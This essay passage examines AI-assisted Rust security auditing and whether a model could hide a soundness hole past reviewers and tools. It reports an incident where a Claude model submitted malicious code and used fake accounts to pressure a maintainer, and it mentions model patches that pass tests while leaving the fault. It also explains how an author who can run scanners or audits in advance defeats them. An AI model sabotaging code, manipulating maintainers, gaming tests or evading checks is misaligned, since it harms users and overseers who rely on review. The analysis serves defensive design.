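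Maintainers had fixed 24 of the 78 reported defects and rejected none. All 24 fixes came from five projects, which had received 39 of the reports. The maintainers of `mlua`, for example, had fixed all ten of theirs. The other 39 reports went to eight projects that had not yet fixed any. Whether an audit makes a crate safer therefore depends heavily on who maintains it.

The backlog is much larger in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives companies access to a model for finding vulnerabilities in their own software. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, where it flagged 23,019 potential vulnerabilities. Security firms or Anthropic reviewed 1,752 of those rated high or critical and confirmed over 90% as valid, but the reviewed findings are less than 8% of the total. Anthropic says the bottleneck is people's capacity to check,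 report and fix the bugs.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that almost none of the vulnerabilities had been patched and that Anthropic would not release details. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay is due to overworked maintainers and how much to reports of little importance.

The models' own severity ratings are not a reliable guide to which reports to check first. In a sample of 27 findings described in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, 14 had the wrong severity. Of those 14 ratings, 13 were too high, so a maintainer who started with the highest-rated reports would spend time on some that did not deserve priority.

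Even accurate reports may not be worth a maintainer's time. Keles (2026), in *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?*, describes filing more than 500 bug reports in a month and wondering whether bugs that billions of people had never encountered were important. This is a fair question about most software, but it applies less to unsound Rust interfaces, because reviewers rely on soundness when they skip safe code. It is still a good reason to start by fixing the holes that ordinary programs can reach.

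Models could also reduce the load by writing the fixes, but the evidence for this is weaker. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious vulnerabilities. The models seldom closed every known attack route without making the program behave incorrectly. Some patches added a fragile check that passed the tests but left the underlying fault. Newer models may do better.

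Some fixes also require a decision from a maintainer. The maintainers of `git2`, for example, had to label their fix for the data race a breaking change, because programs that moved a diff between threads would no longer compile.

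## Could a model hide a memory-safety hole?

Language models now write much of the Rust code that people and other models have to audit. Bun (2026) reports that its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of Bun's move to Rust. In *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)*, Matsakis (2026) quotes fellow Rust developer David Tolnay as saying that Meta's engineers had written twice as much in-house Rust so far that year as in the previous nine years combined.

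A model in this position might plant a soundness hole on purpose, because someone instructs it to or because it has aims its developers did not intend. In a July 2026 test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026).

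The worry about hidden memory-safety holes depends on five claims:

1. A capable model can write a soundness hole.
2. The code compiles and passes its tests.
3. Human reviewers miss the hole.
4. Auditing tools miss it too.
5. The hole is useful to an attacker.

Most of the evidence about these claims comes from accidental bugs. The programmers who wrote the Binder bug and the unsound bindings were trying to write correct code, and researchers tested scanners and model auditors on bugs of that kind. *Yuga* used 27 artificial bugs, but as test cases for tools rather than as attempts to deceive a reviewer.

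### Writing a hole that compiles

Writing an unsound function takes almost no skill. The example `read_at` has one line of unsafe code and is unsound only because it lacks a check. Models can also work with much subtler holes. Claude produced the safe program behind compiler issue 160525, and the agents that audited bindings to foreign code found 191 cases of undefined behaviour that safe code alone could trigger.

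Those models were looking for existing holes and reported what they found. Adding a new hole that nobody notices is a different task, but it takes much the same knowledge of where soundness fails.

Models also introduce faults by accident. Crustify's agents wrote 21 unsound defects into new bindings before other agents caught them. *SafeTrans* (Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues, 2026) had six models translate 2,653 C programs into Rust and found that some classes of vulnerability survived the translation. The best of those models, GPT-4o, is far weaker than current ones, so the result is weak evidence of how often today's models make such mistakes.

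A soundness hole is undefined behaviour in a program that the compiler accepts, so successful compilation can't rule one out. This matters because some programmers treat compilation as strong evidence of correctness. Matsakis quotes Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who called Rust perfect for agents because "if it compiles it's ~correct".

Matsakis, who helped design Rust, partly agrees but trusts neither tests nor types on their own. An agent's code often passes the first few tests and then fails the next one badly, because the agent has misunderstood what the program should do. Rust's type system catches many of these mistakes, but it cannot show that a program is correct.

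Tests are weaker still if the model that wrote the function also wrote the tests. It might test `read_at` with only valid indices, whether by oversight or to hide the hole. A team can reduce this problem by having a person write the tests, or a second model that has not seen the first one's tests.

### What reviewers can see

Expert reviewers have missed accidental holes. Bae and colleagues found several in the Rust standard library, and the Linux developers accepted a Binder comment that did not account for a temporary list.

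These cases do not give a detection rate. When a reviewer catches a hole before the code is merged, usually no one publishes an advisory, so the public record consists mainly of misses. To measure the rate, researchers would have to give reviewers code with a known number of planted flaws and count how many they find. Even then, reviewers who know they are in an experiment may read more carefully than they do at work.

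Intent could make a hole harder or easier to find. A dishonest author can choose where to put it and how to explain the surrounding code, but the hole remains in the project's history under the author's name and has to get past every later review. Finding the hole rarely proves intent, because a missing bounds check looks the same whether or not the author meant to leave it out.

The volume of code is a more immediate problem. Bun's Rust version had 13,365 unsafe blocks in May 2026. At five minutes per block, a reviewer would need about 1,100 hours, not counting time for the safe code the blocks depend on. IFP, an American think tank that proposes rewriting 100 million lines of critical code in Rust, argues that human review time has become the main bottleneck in such projects.

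A hole's type also affects how likely a reviewer is to notice it. New unsafe code is the easiest to find, because searching a proposed change for the `unsafe` keyword takes seconds. A project can automatically require a second reviewer whenever the search finds a match.

A broken assumption in nearby safe code isn't marked this way. Adding the method `grow_by_two` to an array type makes an existing unsafe block read outside its buffer, but the change contains no `unsafe`, so the search finds nothing. A project can cover such cases by requiring a second reviewer for every change to a module that contains unsafe code, though this takes more work.

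Code that exploits a compiler hole isn't marked either, but it often looks unusual. The known programs for issue 25860 take a function whose argument is a reference to a reference and convert that function to a function pointer. The program for issue 160525 indexes an array with an expression that moves the array's contents. Ordinary code rarely does either, so a script could list the places that do.

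A reviewer can be stricter than the compiler and ask the author to explain or rewrite the few lines that match. This works only for holes that somebody has reported and that need unusual code. The hole in issue 164250 needs little more than a field assignment, which would be much harder to pick out.

### Recall against an author who can run the tool

UnsafeChecker found 68% of the known bugs in its benchmark. It would find a smaller share of bugs planted by an author who can run it too.

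Suppose an author could introduce any one of 100 holes, and a scanner would report 68 of them. If an honest author introduces one by accident, the scanner has a 68% chance of catching it. A dishonest author can scan the code before submitting it and keep only a hole that the scanner misses, which reduces the scanner's recall to zero.

Audits by language models are less predictable, because two audits with the same instructions can find different defects. If every audit has a 30% chance of finding any given hole, the author could run three audits that miss a hole, and the reviewer's audit would still have a 30% chance of finding it.

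The result changes if the 30% is an average of 60% for half of the holes and zero for the other half, as in the earlier example. Only 6.4% (0.4³) of the findable holes survive three audits, but all the unfindable ones do. Findable holes then make up 6% of the survivors (0.064/1.064), and the reviewer's audit catches 60% of those, so its recall against this author is 3.6%.

The audits of `git2` show the same effect when the author and the reviewer use different models. With full guidance, the open model found 25 of the 51 known defects that were not yet public, or 49%. The closed model had missed 25 of the 51, and the open model found only seven of those, or 28%. If an author had used the closed model to screen out detectable flaws, the open model's recall would have dropped by nearly half. Both percentages are too high because they exclude defects that every audit missed, and all the defects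 were accidental.

Companies usually give coding agents a compiler, tests and scanners, because agents write better code when they can check it. This also shows the agents which checks their code has to pass, so a further check is more useful if the agent cannot run it. That check could be private tests, a model the agent cannot access, or a person who reviews the code without a fixed checklist.

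Checks that work in different ways are especially useful together. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) compares two tools that Google uses on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Over six months, the language-model system BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37, with a 25% overlap in the specific bugs. Groß warns that this comparison tends to underestimate the overlap, which was roughly 60% in separate experiments. Even a 60% overlap leaves many bugs that only one of the tools can find, so an author who had tested a flaw against one tool could not assume that it would escape the other.

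Suppose code must pass three checks that its author could not try in advance, each with an independent 28% chance of finding a hidden hole. Together, the checks would catch 63% of such holes (1 − 0.72³). Real checks are not fully independent, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above zero.

The author must also hide the hole from future tools. Issue 160525 went unnoticed for seven years, until language models became good enough to find it. A planted hole could be found the same way for as long as anyone keeps the source code.

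The reviewer's rules for handling reports can also let a hole through. Openwall (2026) describes an AI-assisted audit of Rust crates that discarded or downgraded any suspected flaw that lacked a working demonstration, before reporting to maintainers. The audit confirmed 63 findings this way, and its author considers such demonstrations the main safeguard of quality. The rule is sensible for accidental bugs, since false reports waste maintainers' time, but a flaw that is hard to trigger is also hard to demonstrate. A team that suspects the code's author of hiding a flaw should therefore look at the discarded suspicions too.

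### What a hole is worth to an attacker

A soundness hole is useful to an attacker only if they can get a running program to reach it. The first Binder CVE only caused crashes, and on most phones Android's memory allocator would have stopped the overflow in CrabbyAVIF. Many holes in bindings appear only if the calling program uses the library in an unusual way. An attacker who can only send data to that program cannot change how it calls the library, and one who can write the calling code usually has simpler ways to do harm.

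Ordinary logic flaws, which involve no memory error, can be just as serious. `zip-rs`, a Rust crate with about 10 million downloads a week, had one rated 10 out of 10 for severity, according to OpenNET's *Уязвимости в Rust-библиотеках zip-rs и librsvg* (2026). A ZIP archive describes its files in a central directory and again in a header before each file. One of the crate's interfaces relied on the directory, and another gave priority to the headers. A virus scanner could therefore find a harmless picture in an archive from which another program would unpack malware.

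Openwall similarly concludes that Rust removes many memory-safety bugs but leaves other security bugs. The audit's results included two bugs in Chromium's Rust image-processing code and six in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

A memory error is most useful to an attacker when simpler attacks are blocked. Services that run strangers' code often compile it to WebAssembly so that it can access only its own block of memory. The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) reports two flaws that could let code escape this restriction in Wasmtime, a WebAssembly runtime written in Rust. Both were in its code generator, Cranelift, and one affected only ARM64 processors. Because the attacker controls the code in this setting, they can exploit a flaw even if only a contrived program triggers it.

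A hole could also help an author whose reviewers look closely at every call that opens a file or a network connection, because memory corruption can lead to the same result without such a call in the new code. The claim that a hidden hole is useful is therefore convincing for sandboxes and closely reviewed code. For most other projects, an attacker would have little reason to choose a memory-safety hole over a logic flaw or a malicious dependency.

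### Forbidding unsafe code

A team can put `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` at the top of a crate. The compiler then reports an error for any unsafe block, function or trait implementation that a programmer writes there, and for some risky attributes, such as the one that fixes a function's name so that other languages can call it. A weaker setting, `deny`, lets programmers make exceptions for parts of the crate, but `forbid` does not.

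docs.rs' *GIF en- and decoding library* shows this setting on the first line of a crate that reads and writes GIF images. Most crates could add it at little cost, since about four in five do not use the keyword anyway.

The ban prevents new unsafe code and also limits the damage from broken assumptions in nearby safe code. A method like `grow_by_two` can still set a wrong length, but without unsafe code in the module, nothing there uses that length to read memory unchecked. A program that relies on the length might give wrong answers or panic, but it would not corrupt memory.

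However, the ban covers only one crate. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes Rust's guarantee as applying if neither the code nor any of its dependencies uses `unsafe`. Ordinary programs cannot meet that condition because the standard library contains so much unsafe code. A crate with the ban can still call an unsound function in a dependency, and safe code could reach the holes that Bae reported in the standard library.

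The ban does not stop programs that exploit soundness holes in the compiler. The joke crate `cve-rs` uses the weaker `deny` setting, but its memory errors need no unsafe code, so `forbid` would not prevent them either. The ban also does not prevent logic flaws like the one in `zip-rs`.

Another gap is that a crate can include a build script, `build.rs`, which Rust's build tool, Cargo, compiles and runs before it compiles the crate itself. The script runs on the developer's machine, where it can read files and connect to the internet without any unsafe code.

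In the Rust users' forum thread *Bug still unresolved since 2015 (cve-rs)*, one person hoped that banning `unsafe` would make even hostile source code harmless. Another replied that creating a file is, and always will be, a safe operation in Rust, and suggested capability security, in which code can affect something outside the program only if it has received a handle for that thing. The crate `cap_std` offers versions of the standard library's functions that work this way. A team could rely on it only if they ensured that the untrusted code and its dependencies never used the normal functions, and if Rust's developers fixed every soundness bug.

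The ban works well against honest mistakes, which are what Rust's guarantee is meant to prevent. It removes some of a malicious author's options but leaves the easiest ones open.

### The arrayref attack and cargo-vet

On 20 August 2026, an attacker published malicious versions of three Rust crates from their maintainer's account. The best known was `arrayref`, a small set of tools for working with parts of arrays. Goregaokar (2026), writing for Rust's security team in *Supply chain attack on arrayref*, says the attacker had probably compromised the maintainer's computer or password.

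According to the security company StepSecurity, the new version of `arrayref` differed from the previous one only in its list of dependencies, which now included a crate called `proc-macro1`. That crate contained the real source code of the popular `proc-macro2`, so projects that used it still compiled and passed their tests. `proc-macro1` also contained a build script that downloaded malware.

Developers could trigger the attack just by having Cargo check their code for errors. As JFrog's *Compromised Rust crates on crates.io silently execute malware at build time* points out, Cargo runs build scripts during such a check, and some editors start one automatically. Miri also builds a project's dependencies through Cargo, so a developer who used it to look for memory errors in an affected project would have run the malware first.

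The security team received a report about `proc-macro1` at 07:15 UTC, the same minute the malicious `arrayref` went online. The team deleted that version after 86 minutes and the last of the three after 107. In that time, users downloaded the malicious `arrayref` 2,285 times, less than 10% of all `arrayref` downloads, according to RustSec's *arrayref 0.3.10 was removed from crates.io due to a malicious dependency* (2026). Most projects kept using an older version because they had a lockfile, which records the exact version of each dependency.

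A search for unsafe code would not have helped here, but a reviewer could have noticed other warning signs. Wiz's *arrayref and other rust crates hijacked in supply chain attack* notes that `arrayref` had never had a dependency in its ten years. The new dependency had appeared that same morning from a new account called `dtolney`, one letter different from `dtolnay`, the name used by the maintainer of the real `proc-macro2`.

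Mozilla's tool cargo-vet is meant to make somebody look at such changes. It records which versions of each dependency a trusted person has audited, and reports an error if a project uses any other version. An auditor can review just the differences from an earlier version instead of the whole dependency, and for `arrayref` those differences were very short. cargo-vet would also have required an audit of `proc-macro1`, including its build script.

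The tool protects developers only if they run it before the build. Its exceptions could also help an attacker. A project that adopts cargo-vet normally exempts its existing dependencies to avoid auditing hundreds of crates at once. It can also trust everything that a certain person publishes for a given crate. If a project had trusted the maintainer of `arrayref` in this way, cargo-vet would have accepted the malicious version, though not its new dependency.

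cargo-vet is less effective against a hidden soundness hole, because it only records that somebody has read the code. Its usual standard for code in finished products requires auditors to understand every unsafe block and every use of powerful features such as network access. They do not have to check all of the crate's logic. If an auditor misses a hole, the record still marks the crate as approved, and other organisations that import the record repeat the mistake.

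Unlike most of the evidence on soundness holes, the `arrayref` case involves a deliberate attack. Aikido's *Compromised Rust crate onering performs code exfiltration* describes another build-script attack on Rust developers, which sent the source code of a project's latest commit to a remote server. Neither attacker needed a memory error, which supports the view that soundness holes are rarely an attacker's easiest option. But both attacks were discovered, and an attack that used a quieter method would be less likely to be known.

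### Google's rewrite of giflib

Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* presents an AI-assisted Rust rewrite of giflib, a C library that reads and writes GIF images. The rewrite is part of a wider effort, which Jonkers (2026) describes in *Trifecta Tech Foundation welcomes Google as Gold Sponsor*, to replace widely used C and C++ libraries with memory-safe versions. Nobody has suggested that the new code contains a deliberate flaw, but the project shows what thorough checking of a model's code can and cannot catch.

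According to 何 (2026), in *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞*, Google engineers Bastian Kersting and Max Hils had Google's Gemini model translate about 3,000 lines of C into Rust. They kept the original function names so that existing C programs could use the Rust version. Gemini had trouble with pointer ownership and lifetimes, especially where Rust and C exchange data, and people had to correct those parts.

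The engineers then compared the two versions by running both on more than 30 million real GIF files and requiring the decoded images to match exactly. A fuzzer also ran 200 million tests on generated inputs over six days.

The fuzzing exposed two faults in the original C code. The decompression code mishandled an unusual case, and an earlier patch had introduced a write outside a buffer. Outside researchers later reported the buffer fault as CVE-2026-26740. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-26740*, a function could overwrite an existing block of image settings without checking how much memory the block had. The flaw did not affect Google's own systems because Google had already replaced the C library in them.

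These checks cover different kinds of hole:

| Check | What it would probably catch | What could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Rust compiler | Memory errors in safe code | Faults in the unsafe code that talks to C, and compiler holes |
| Human work on the boundary with C | Wrong ownership or lifetimes in the code that people corrected | Wrong assumptions in code that they did not examine |
| 30 million real files | Translation errors that change ordinary images | Faults that only unusual files trigger |
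| Fuzzing of both versions | Crashes, and different results on generated files | Logic flaws that both versions share, and faults that need rare inputs or a different order of calls |

The comparison on real files is good evidence that the Rust version works in normal use. If 30 million randomly chosen files produce no difference, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate on similar files is below about one in 10 million. But an attacker does not choose files at random, so this figure is almost useless for judging the risk from a file designed to trigger a hole.

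The team could not have banned unsafe code from the whole library, because C programs pass it raw pointers and Rust code has to use `unsafe` to dereference them. The other GIF crate can forbid unsafe code because its interface is for Rust programs. The team could still keep all its unsafe code in one small crate at the boundary with C and ban it from the decoder. A reviewer would then know where to look for unsafe code and the assumptions it relies on.

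When Runtime Verification, a company that checks software with formal methods, rewrote a small part of the Linux kernel in safe Rust, its developers marked and explained every place where the Rust version departed from the C. Reviewers can check these differences one by one, and any difference without an explanation deserves attention. The developers also kept the original buffer-size calculation, because the C bug they wanted to rule out depended on it. A simpler test setup could have passed without creating the conditions for the bug.

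People can read all of a 3,000-line library. The 100 million lines that IFP hopes to secure would equal more than 33,000 libraries of that size, and few of them would get as much attention. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) concludes that even this project showed a need for continuing human oversight.

After the rewrite, Google stopped running the decoder in an operating-system sandbox, which made the slowest requests faster. This is a reasonable trade-off if the concern is accidental bugs, because Android's Rust code has rarely had memory-safety vulnerabilities. It is harder to justify if whoever wrote the code might be hostile, because a sandbox limits the damage from a hole even when every reviewer and tool has missed it.
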